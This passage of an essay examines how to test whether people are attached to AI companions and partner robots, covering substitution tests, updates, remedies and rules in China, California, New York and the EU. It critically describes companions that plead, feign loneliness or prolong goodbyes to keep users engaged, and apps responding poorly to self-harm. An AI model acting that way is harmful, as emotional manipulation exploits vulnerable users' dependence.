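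Khan and Blagrove's substitution test, which offers an owner copies of a robot with and without its history, can be more exact for software. Two robots of the same model still differ in their scratches and the sound of their motors, but a researcher with access to an agent's software can copy it, change one component and hide from the user which version she is talking to. The researcher can also restore the agent's memories afterwards, so that they contain no record of the test.

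| What the researcher changes | What the user cares about if she rejects the new version |
|---|---|
| The model | How this model talks and reasons |
| The character's name and manner | The character |
| The shared memories, replaced by a list of facts about the user | Their past together |
| Only the account, after telling her about the move | Having the original |

The list of facts is there because an agent that knows nothing about the user is also less useful. Without the list, she might prefer her own agent only because she doesn't have to explain again who her sister is. The researcher also needs several sessions for each comparison, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and even two identical copies will give different replies.

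Suppose that Ines has talked to a companion called Rowan for 18 months. On 12 evenings she has two conversations, one with Rowan and one with a version that runs on a newer model, and says which she thinks is Rowan. She is right ten times. Someone guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time (79 chances in 4,096), so she can detect the change of model. In another 12 sessions the alternative is an exact copy of Rowan in a new account, and she is right six times, the average result for guessing. The researcher then tells her which is the original and which is the copy, and lets her choose between them. She talks to the original on 11 of the next 12 evenings.

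Ines is selective by Khan and Blagrove's rule, because she prefers the original to a copy with the same history. The original here is the account in which the relationship took place, not a physical object, since the company may run each reply on a different machine. Her preference need not mean that she is confused about the technology. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, cites experiments by Rips, Blok and Newman in which people judged whether an object was still the same one partly by whether it had developed out of the original, not only by how similar it looked. Ru adds that such a history can affect a user's judgement only if the user knows or believes something about it, so the researcher has to test Ines both before and after telling her about it.

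The two results also predict different losses. If the company retired the old model, Ines could lose something she values even if her account and memories survived. If it moved her account without telling her, she would probably never notice.

Khan and Blagrove suggest another test, in which the researcher offers to transfer the agent's history to a different user and watches for resistance. This would work badly for a companion like Rowan, because most people would object to a stranger receiving 18 months of their private conversations, whether or not they were attached to the agent.

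### What users found when they moved a companion

Many users have tried a rougher version of this experiment by moving a companion to another service. Yuan and colleagues found that saving every conversation didn't always bring the companion back. One user's companion no longer seemed aware of their past and mentioned events that had never happened between them. Another still used loving words, but the user found its replies cold. In a more successful move, a user could still talk naturally with the companion and found that it remembered earlier details. Another user felt that a rebuilt companion had returned, and described the character as its anchor, the model as its foundation and the shared memories as its substance.

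People who moved their companions off ChatGPT had similarly mixed results. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes users who switched to services such as Claude, Grok and Gemini. One reported that the companion still said the same things, "maybe a little less poetic". *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes a man who had spent months building a romantic companion on GPT-4o. After OpenAI withdrew the model, he tried to move the persona elsewhere and called the result "a xerox of a Xerox".

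These accounts show that some users care about more than a name and a chat history. They can't show which component mattered, because moving to a new app usually changes the model and the memory system too. The users also knew that they had moved, so the agent may have seemed unfamiliar to some of them because they expected it to.

To explain the mixed results, Ru proposes that over a long relationship, the user learns which features identify this particular agent and gives them more weight. After a change, she considers whether the important features survived rather than how many did, so a familiar sense of humour might make up for an unfamiliar voice. The theory predicts that she might not recognise an agent that kept 95% of its data if the missing 5% included the way it always greeted her. It also predicts that small changes, each acceptable by itself, could add up until she no longer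 recognises the agent. Ru wrote mainly about robots with bodies and presents these as predictions that nobody has tested over a long relationship.

Hwang and colleagues found that over four weeks, people's views of a plain new chatbot converged on their views of their own companion, which suggests that some users are less selective than they think. The new chatbot had only a few lines of general instructions, though it remembered earlier sessions. But participants rated the two and never had to choose between them. Only 84 of the 110 who began were still taking part in the fourth week, and those who left may have disliked the new chatbot.

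### Comfort and exploration when help never leaves

The safe-haven test needs little change, and a matched agent costs far less than a second robot. At home, the assessor should give most weight to occasions when a trusted person was just as easy to reach, because a phone is often both the nearest and the preferred source of comfort, which makes it hard to tell why the user turned to it.

The assessor should also check whether the agent helps users who seek it as a safe haven, since it may be a bad one. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm.

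The secure-base criterion is harder to test with a phone agent because the user never has to leave the agent behind. She can take it to a job interview, get suggested answers from it in the waiting room and discuss every mistake with it on the bus home. She may do more than she used to and still have few chances to find out what she can do alone.

An assessor could separate these possibilities by varying, with the user's consent, when she can reach the agent. She might have it all day on some days, only in the evening on others, and not at all on others. If the agent is a secure base, she should try as many new things on evening-only days as on days with full access, because knowing that she can reach it later should be enough. If she tries new things only while she can consult it, she is using it as a guide, which may also be useful but won't help her much when she can't reach it.

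The evidence from people in romantic relationships with AI is mixed. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults. Participants said that the relationship had taught them social skills and given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. They also compared it to a drug they could not quit, and said that it left them less interested in romance with people. An assessor would need to know whom participants had turned down, because someone who turns down only unkind partners and someone who now turns down everyone could both say they had gained the confidence to wait.

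### Updates that change the figure without removing it

An outage separates a user from the agent much as a repair separates an owner from a robot, so the ordinary test for separation distress still applies. An update can leave the agent available but make it unfamiliar, as happened to Replika and ChatGPT users. An assessor who records only whether the user could still open the app will miss the loss of the familiar agent.

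Khan and Blagrove suggest borrowing the still-face procedure from infant research, in which a parent stays in the room but briefly stops responding. An agent could do the same for less than a minute. This is far kinder than taking a companion away for a week, but a silent text agent looks just like a bad connection. They warn that distress at an unresponsive partner is hard to distinguish from irritation at a broken tool. The procedure would probably work better with an agent that has a voice or an animated face.

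People who live with someone whose personality is changing face a similar problem. Ru cites research by Lewis and Riley on the spouses of people with dementia. Spouses who felt that the relationship had lost its continuity tended to report difficulties with communication, challenging behaviour and dependence in everyday tasks. The feeling was not significantly associated with overall cognitive decline. This research suggests that an assessor should ask what an update changed as well as how much, though it doesn't show how users respond to updates.

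De Freitas argues that abrupt updates make support seem unreliable, which could lead to attachment anxiety and constant requests for reassurance, but he hasn't tested this. If he is right, a user who checks her companion every hour after an update may be reacting sensibly to the risk that the company will change it again, and an assessor shouldn't assume that she has always been this anxious with people.

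### De Freitas's case for unusually strong attachment

De Freitas makes the strongest claims about software companions. He argues that their users show all four markers of attachment. He also argues that the companions provoke especially strong attachment behaviour, and so calls them "hyper attachment objects". He bases this second argument on the comparison of features in the table below, where "yes" means that he considers the feature at least partly characteristic of that kind of figure.

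| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seems to understand feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Available on demand | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affirms the person's feelings | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Unlikely to judge | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Invites care | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

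AI companions are the only figures in the comparison with all seven features. This helps to explain why someone might prefer a chatbot to a diary or a favourite singer. But the comparison only gives reasons why attachment might form, which Rabb and colleagues would call potential attachment. It can't show that attachment has formed. It also leaves out protection, such as a husband driving his wife to hospital or a dog barking at a burglar, which an agent that only talks can't provide.

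In De Freitas's own surveys, Replika ranked above other technologies but below pets and close family members. This supports a more modest version of the claim, that attachment to AI companions may be unusually strong for software but not compared with attachments in general.

Khan and Blagrove would not yet call these relationships attachments. They classify De Freitas and colleagues' study of the updates as evidence only of an affectional tie. The other rows below apply Khan and Blagrove's criteria to evidence they don't discuss in detail.

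| Evidence | De Freitas's reading | Reading under the stricter criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Replika users talk to it every day | Proximity seeking | Unclear, since people carry phones for other reasons |
| Users grieved after updates | Separation distress, one marker of attachment | A tie, but nobody offered users a matched alternative |
| Talking to a companion relieved loneliness | Safe haven | Relief, but researchers told participants to talk to it |
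| Students with a companion felt more connected to their university | Secure base | A benefit, but nobody varied whether they could reach it |

De Freitas, Khan and Blagrove agree that the grief was real. De Freitas treats it as one of four markers that together indicate attachment, whereas Khan and Blagrove treat it as a condition that many weaker ties also meet. De Freitas also points out that signs of poor mental health, and a wish to restore the old version, were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment partner. Attachment theory predicts this pattern, but both measures came from the same posts, so the pattern could also arise because some users write more intensely than others.

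The stricter reading is better supported, because nobody has yet run the tests that would show whether a companion serves as a safe haven or secure base. Until then, an assessor can't assume that a Replika user is attached to the companion or rule it out.

### What a body adds

Some effects of a partner's presence require a body. Skin-to-skin contact steadies a newborn's heart rate and temperature, and slow, affectionate touch reduces pain. Khan and Blagrove think that no current robot can steady heart rate and temperature this way, because the effect depends on continuous, responsive warmth. UBTech claims that owners feel the U1's warmth in a hug, but that warmth would have to be continuous and responsive before anyone could credit the robot with the same effect.

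Other effects don't depend on touch. A voice on a phone might help someone recover from stress, and people can synchronize with the timing of its speech. Khan and Blagrove predict that a language model, an animated character and a robot that can't provide touch should all produce the same set of bodily effects. A robot that responds with touch should differ from them only in the effects that need contact.

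They also argue that sharing a room with a robot can strengthen effects such as synchrony and relief from stress. The two statements are compatible only if "the same" refers to the kinds of effect, not their size. In the research they cite, a physical body increased social presence, the sense of being with someone, when people could touch the robot, but had no effect or a negative one when they could not. This gives some support to the view that touch matters.

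Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, compared a robot with a chatbot. For two weeks, 26 university students did daily therapy exercises at home, 14 with a small robot in a crocheted cover and 12 with a chatbot. GPT-3.5, now an old model, ran the exercises in both groups. The researchers measured how often students actively engaged with the exercise and how often they made intimate disclosures of opinions, judgements or emotions.

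| Share of students' replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate disclosures | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Active engagement | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

The students opened up more to the robot over time and less to the chatbot. The study was small, and the robot came with a speaker, a voice and researchers who helped set it up, so its body may not explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't test Khan and Blagrove's prediction, because disclosure isn't one of the bodily effects they describe. A student may tell a robot more without going to it when frightened. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about chatbots apply unchanged to robots that run on the same model.

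Robots and agents are already becoming harder to tell apart. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* (Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani, 2025) describes humanoid companions as language models with a body. The U1, with its phone app, is an example. *Deco* (2026) describes a design that starts with an object someone already treasures and gives it a digital character. Its designers reason that a new robot can't inherit the familiar feel and history of an old toy.

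When one persona runs on both a robot and a phone, the assessor can use the robot's absence for repair to test what the owner is attached to. If she is content with the phone while the robot is away, she is probably attached to the persona. If she talks to the persona on the phone every night and still sleeps badly, the robot's body matters to her too. The assessor also has to count her use of both devices together, because an owner who used to leave her partner at home when she met friends may now spend the meal answering its messages on her phone.

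### Assistants that people rely on for practical help

Many people who get companionship from AI use a general-purpose assistant. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The definition is broad and includes people who used a model for amusement, advice on personal matters or romantic chat. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 11% of these users said they would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family, while 59% preferred friends or family.

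Far more people use AI for companionship than feel a bond with it. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no age group had a higher rate.

People's descriptions of their use can also mislead. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of participants' conversation logs showed companionship-like behaviour, although only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Some of that gap may come from a broad definition of companionship, since a person can thank a chatbot or complain to it about the weather without wanting a friend. An assessor should look at what users do when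 upset, regardless of how they describe the software.

Practical reliance can look like attachment on a questionnaire. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) examined dependence on chatbots among young adults, very few of whom used them for companionship. One questionnaire item describes feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when unable to use AI chatbots. A student with an essay due the next morning might well agree with it without being emotionally attached to the chatbot. Yet participants, even those classed as dependent, typically gave the lowest of five ratings to the statement that they were emotionally dependent on chatbots.

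*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) has a more useful item, about whether people would feel sad and anxious because they feared losing their emotional connection with the AI. The item specifies what they fear losing, so someone worried only about an essay should disagree with it. However, it still concerns a feared loss instead of a real one.

Separation distress is likely to be harder to tell apart from practical worry when agents book, pay and write on the user's behalf. Suppose Piotr, a self-employed plumber, has an agent that answers customers, orders parts and chats with him in the van. When it fails for a day, he is frantic, rings the company four times and can't sleep. These are signs of separation distress, but he may also be worried about the nine customers waiting for him.

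An assessor can separate attachment from practical reliance by changing one thing at a time. For a few days, the agent keeps its character and memories but can't act, while a human assistant does its work. For another few days, a different character takes over with the same powers and the same facts about the business. If Piotr is calm in the first period and misses the old character in the second, he may be attached to it. If he barely notices the new character, his reliance is practical, though it could still harm him, for instance if he can no longer price a job himself.

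Practical help doesn't rule out attachment, though. Children rely on their parents for food as well as comfort, and an agent that can call an ambulance offers some of the protection that a chatbot lacks. If Piotr turned to the agent for reassurance after a fall, and not only to cancel his appointments, the assessor would have a reason to test whether it serves as a safe haven for him.

Agents that act for their users also make some of the records used to judge harm less reliable. Bashir's assessor could count the people Bashir contacted each week because he had contacted them himself. Piotr's agent might send birthday greetings, answer his brother and arrange a dinner that Piotr later cancels, and his social life would look full in the records. The assessor should count the messages Piotr wrote himself and the dinners he attended.

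### Attachment anxiety and chatbot use

Several surveys suggest that people with insecure attachment are more drawn to chatbots. Saracini and colleagues cite studies in which people high in attachment anxiety or avoidance were more likely to engage emotionally with AI and to see it as a reliable source of support. They also cite evidence that the link between attachment style and dependence on AI companions varies with how much people trust others.

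The interviews by Lin and Hou suggest what avoidant people may get from a chatbot. They spoke to seven undergraduates who used ChatGPT and were in romantic relationships. The secure students described it as one tool among other kinds of support. Avoidant students used it to keep their feelings away from their partners, and one called it a possible "crutch" that would spare them from being vulnerable to another person. But the students chose their own attachment styles after a short explanation. None chose the anxious style, so the study provides no evidence about the group that worries people most.

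Most people with insecure attachment presumably never bond with a chatbot, so a high score for insecurity is a poor way to find those who will. A survey that measures anxiety and use at the same time can't show which came first. If De Freitas's argument about updates is right, an unreliable companion could itself make users anxious. The link with insecure attachment may also differ between products. Shu and colleagues cite research suggesting that secure people are more likely to see companion robots as responsive, which could make them quicker to trust one.

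An assessor who finds that a user has high attachment anxiety should ask how she behaved in earlier relationships with people. If she messages the agent every hour and used to message her boyfriends as often, the agent probably didn't create the habit, although an agent that answers within seconds gives her little reason to stop.

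## Acting on a finding: product changes, safe withdrawal and legal duties

Bashir's brother wants the assessor to take away the robot that has kept Bashir from his choir, his family and his clinic. The assessor should start with a narrower change that addresses the test the robot failed. Removing the robot might get Bashir out of the house, but he slept badly the last time it was away, and he has diabetes to manage.

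| What the assessor found | What to recommend |
|---|---|
| The robot pleads or looks hurt when the owner leaves | The maker removes that behaviour and leaves the rest alone |
| It comforts the owner but doesn't help them explore | Regular plans with other people |
| The owner turns to it in emergencies it can't handle | A named person for it to contact |
| Any matched robot would do as well | A replacement, if this one breaks |
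| The owner wants only this robot | Repair |
| The owner has lost a practical skill | Practice without the machine, with a person as backup |
| An update or closure caused the harm | Notice, a gradual ending and a copy of the shared history |

### Changing the robot before removing it

Simulated distress at goodbyes is the easiest fault to fix, and the wellness app Flourish already avoids it. Wen's psychologist could ask the maker to stop the robot from telling Wen how lonely the flat will be. She has no reason to recommend anything more, because Wen's dependence doesn't look harmful.

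Even a small fix needs care because owners can experience an update as a loss, as Replika's users did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a similar reaction when Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide. They think the ban was needed, but several users called it "absolute hell". A maker should therefore tell owners beforehand exactly what it will change.

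If the robot gives comfort but isn't a secure base, the remedy is to direct the owner towards other people. Khan and Blagrove want designers to build agents that pass a user's distress on to humans. Such a robot might calm a woman after a nightmare and then suggest that she ring her sister. Bashir probably needs more than suggestions, since he has already broken two promises to his brother. His brother could collect him on Sundays, the clinic could move his appointments to the afternoon, and Bashir could agree to switch the robot off on choir nights. After eight weeks the assessor would again count the lunches, rehearsals and appointments he attended. If they hadn't increased, a longer planned period without the robot would be worth trying.

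A robot that urges its owner to ring a friend helps only if the owner has people to turn to. If a woman has outlived her friends, the assessor first has to find her a lunch club or a regular visitor.

### Why sudden removal can injure

Khan and Blagrove argue that a body with a reliable partner comes to put less effort into steadying itself. When the partner is lost, the body has to resume that work with its normal settings changed, rather than returning to its earlier state. Sometimes the effects of the loss appear only under stress, so an owner might seem fine until her next bad day at work. Other effects, such as those on sleep, are constant but hard to notice. An owner could truthfully say she enjoys her robot without realising that it helps her sleep, and this wouldn't appear in the usage log either. An assessor would need sleep records from before the robot arrived and after it left.

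This prediction comes from research on people and other animals, not from studies of robot owners. Grief in people who lost companions is well documented, but physical harm is not. Still, gradual withdrawal is usually little burden, and an assessor can stop it if the owner gets worse.

For an established dependency, Khan and Blagrove recommend "continuity, and not prohibition", and think competent adults are entitled to choose such a dependency. Continuity is clearly right for Noreen, whose life has widened, and can also be right for Bashir if he keeps the robot but changes how he uses it. If the maker refuses to remove pleas or jealous remarks from the product, continuity is a poor remedy, and the assessor should plan a withdrawal, with human support in place before it starts.

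Research teams can cause the same injury when they collect the robots at the end of a trial. Khan and Blagrove note that study plans often treat this removal as routine, although it may come just when participants rely on the robot most. They ask researchers to plan the ending from the start and to declare which effects on the body they hope to produce. They also recognise that a company could use their criteria for detecting an attachment to create one.

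### Designing an ending

When Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote their paper, no major companion platform had designed a deliberate ending to the relationship between user and companion. The researchers had noticed that users who ended the relationship themselves tended to write about it with more closure. One such user had set rules: no going back to the chat, no "one last message" and no replacement character. The researchers then mocked up an app whose companion is a cloud, because people expect clouds to disperse. The mock-ups illustrate four principles.

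- **Closure.** When a user has, say, contacted a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to end the relationship. The cloud describes it as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end".
- **Restoration.** The app reviews what the user has learned and suggests what to do next. This follows a theory that mourners do best when they alternate between facing a loss and getting on with life.
- **Practice.** The app labels role-play clearly, keeps an exit button in view and afterwards asks how the user might apply what they practised.
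- **Relatedness.** The app encourages the user to contact someone they know and helps them write the message.

They also suggest that companies assess how an update will affect users before releasing it, and run the old and new models side by side for a while. In a "sunset mode", the companion itself would acknowledge the coming change. Users could export their history in an open format.

Nobody has tested these designs, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that user-initiated endings go better is also thin, partly because people who decide to leave differ from people who lose a companion against their will. The researchers' summary of response patterns lists repeated attempts at repair as common after user-initiated endings, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

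Attachment theory also gives a reason to doubt this design. A secure base is supposed to help an anxious person contact a friend, so the cloud would leave just when it was working. Bowlby rejected a similar older view, that children outgrow their ties to their mothers. We also don't expect a shy man to leave his wife because he has made a friend. The design seems better suited to a coaching app, or to a user who already wants to stop, than to a robot in the partner role.

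An exported history lets some users rebuild a companion they recognise, but it can also keep others trying to restore one they have lost. A company could reduce this risk by letting users try the new version while the old one still runs, and by stating which of the model, character and memories will be lost. A companion that announces its own closure shouldn't claim to be afraid, because that would turn the notice into another plea.

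Khan and Blagrove think notice should be proportional to how long people have used a companion. If a company gave one week for every month of use, someone who had used it for two years would get 24 weeks. A bankrupt company couldn't keep that promise, so makers would have to set money aside or arrange for someone else to run the servers. Researchers don't yet know how much notice helps, and a very long period might prolong the dread.

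### Children, care-home residents and isolated older people

Khan and Blagrove oppose experiments that separate young children from a robot, because young children are still forming their ranking of attachment figures and learning to calm themselves. They also oppose such experiments with care-home residents and older adults who need assistance. They would have researchers observe only interruptions that happen anyway. The same caution should apply to remedies. If an assessor recommends taking a robot away from a child, a parent should be ready to take over the comforting and explain where the robot has gone.

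In a care home, managers usually decide when a robot arrives and leaves, so residents have little chance to refuse either. Khan and Blagrove warn that purchasers could use evidence that residents have bonded with a robot to justify cutting staff. They would guard against this by reporting the specific effect, such as faster recovery from stress, and avoiding the general term "social bond".

More precise wording helps, but a manager who wants to save money could just as easily cite faster recovery from stress to justify cutting staff. An assessor could instead record how many hours of human care residents get before and after the robot arrives, and advise the home to buy the robot only if it will keep those hours. A robot may soothe a resident at night, but if the home has cut its night carer, nobody will be there to lift her if she falls.

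The cases for continuity and for adding human contact are both strongest for older people who live alone, because the robot may be their only comfort. Relatives and care workers also need warning before a service closes, since they will probably have to deal with the user's grief.

### What four rules cover

None of the four rules below defines emotional dependence.

| Rule | Physical robots | Emotional dependence | Main duties | Would an attachment-based test help? |
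|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Probably covered, though not named | Mentioned | Warn overdependent users, let people leave, announce closures | Yes, to define overdependence |
| California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025 | Probably covered if they sustain a relationship | Not mentioned | Disclose that it is AI, respond to suicidal users, remind minors to take breaks | Very little |
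| New York's S-3008C | Probably covered | Not a target of its duties | Detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to help, remind them it is a computer | Very little |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covered | Not mentioned | Do not exploit certain vulnerabilities | Yes, alongside evidence of exploitation and harm |

### China's measures on human-like AI

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and keep up an emotional interaction with the public in China. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) of the full text lists care, company and support through text, images, sound, video and similar means. This seems to include a talking robot with a phone app, such as the U1. The law firm Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) likewise treats the Measures and China's new humanoid-robot standards as parts of one framework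 that extends to machines with bodies.

Article 8 forbids providers to indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent. In City-Yuwa's translation, the indulgence must both induce dependence or addiction and damage the user's real relationships. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats damage to relationships as a separate alternative, so dependence alone is enough. If the robots' makers had induced both owners' dependence, they would have broken the rule in Bashir's case on either reading, but in Noreen's only on the second, because she sees more people than before.

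Providers also have to act when they notice signs of overdependence, by reminding the user prominently that the replies come from AI. Every user gets a reminder about time after each two hours of continuous use. Providers can measure hours easily, but hours don't distinguish Noreen from Bashir. Each spends 21 hours a week with a robot, and the log doesn't record Bashir's choir. The assessor's test would distinguish them because it looks for growing reliance alongside a narrowing life. However, to apply it to every user, a provider would have to collect a lot of private information about users' friends and health.

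Regulators could use the test on a sample of consenting users instead. Providers already have to submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Just Security notes that this assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, so regulators could add one. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) also call for clearer definitions and for considering users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable.

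The Measures also impose duties that require no new test. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which would rule out most of the farewell tactics in the audit of companion apps. If a user appears to be in immediate danger of self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. UBTech's plan to give children robots with the face and voice of an absent parent looks hard to reconcile with that ban. The Measures require guidance and prominent risk warnings for older users but do not extend the ban to them, so a robot that looks like a widow's late husband could be lawful.

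If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health has been harmed. The higher figure is only slightly more than the price of one U1 Pro. Regulators can also order the provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat than the fines.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that converse in natural language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so a partner robot would be unlikely to qualify.

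Operators must disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Bashir couldn't sue under the 2025 text merely because the robot had made him dependent, since causing dependence breaches none of these duties. An attachment-based test couldn't establish that a violation had occurred, though it might show how badly one had hurt someone.

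California added protections for children on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that one new law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Another places a four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of toys with AI chatbots for children under 16, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The ban doesn't affect partner robots for adults.

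New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. According to Just Security, it defines an AI companion similarly to California's law and focuses mainly on suicidal users and on reminding people that the companion is a computer. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛艳艳, 2026) explains the contrast with China by arguing that American lawmakers let people decide how close they get to an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide.

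From January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington will go a little further by restricting messages to minors that simulate abandonment. An assessor could check compliance by repeating the goodbye audit with accounts registered to minors.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether the system has a body. Unlike China's rules, Article 5 doesn't require providers to monitor users for dependence.

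Khan and Blagrove say the ban lacks a standard test and propose evidence of dependency in a vulnerable person as a benchmark. That evidence would help but wouldn't be enough, because an 85-year-old who sleeps better with her robot nearby may depend on it without anyone having exploited her. A regulator would also need to show what the product did, perhaps through a goodbye audit, and what the user lost as a result.

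A lonely man of 50 may not have any of the listed vulnerabilities. His case would probably fall under Article 5's separate ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, which protects people whatever their circumstances.

### Whether any rule requires continuity

According to Khan and Blagrove, no regulation requires a company to keep a retired companion running, give notice in proportion to how long people have used it, or preserve its character through updates. This is correct for these four rules, but China's Measures come closer to imposing such duties than the claim suggests. Article 20 requires providers to tell users before ending a service or, if that is impossible, to announce the closure promptly, though it sets no minimum notice period. Article 10 makes providers responsible for safety during upgrades and closures but does not require them to preserve a companion's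 character.

The closures of July 2026 show that the duty to give notice guarantees little. Just Security reports that users of China's two largest AI platforms had ten days' notice before their personas disappeared. The companies removed the personas to comply with the Measures, which are meant to protect users from emotional harm. Someone who had talked to a persona for two years got no more notice than someone who had created one that month.

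Users have stronger rights to their records. Khan and Blagrove point to Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets people take their data to another provider. But that right covers only data the person provided, so it may not extend to the companion's side of the conversation. China's Measures give users a right to copy their chat records, which should include both sides. Neither law entitles users to the model that produced the replies, so Ines could have a complete copy of her 18 months of conversations with Rowan and still be unable to restore Rowan.

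Medical-device makers, by contrast, have strict duties until a device is retired, as Khan and Blagrove note. A regulator could adopt part of that approach by requiring makers of partner robots to state at sale how long they will support the character and what will happen to it afterwards. None of these four rules requires UBTech to keep the U1's language model running for even a year, although Michael Tam says the U1 can accompany its buyer for a lifetime.
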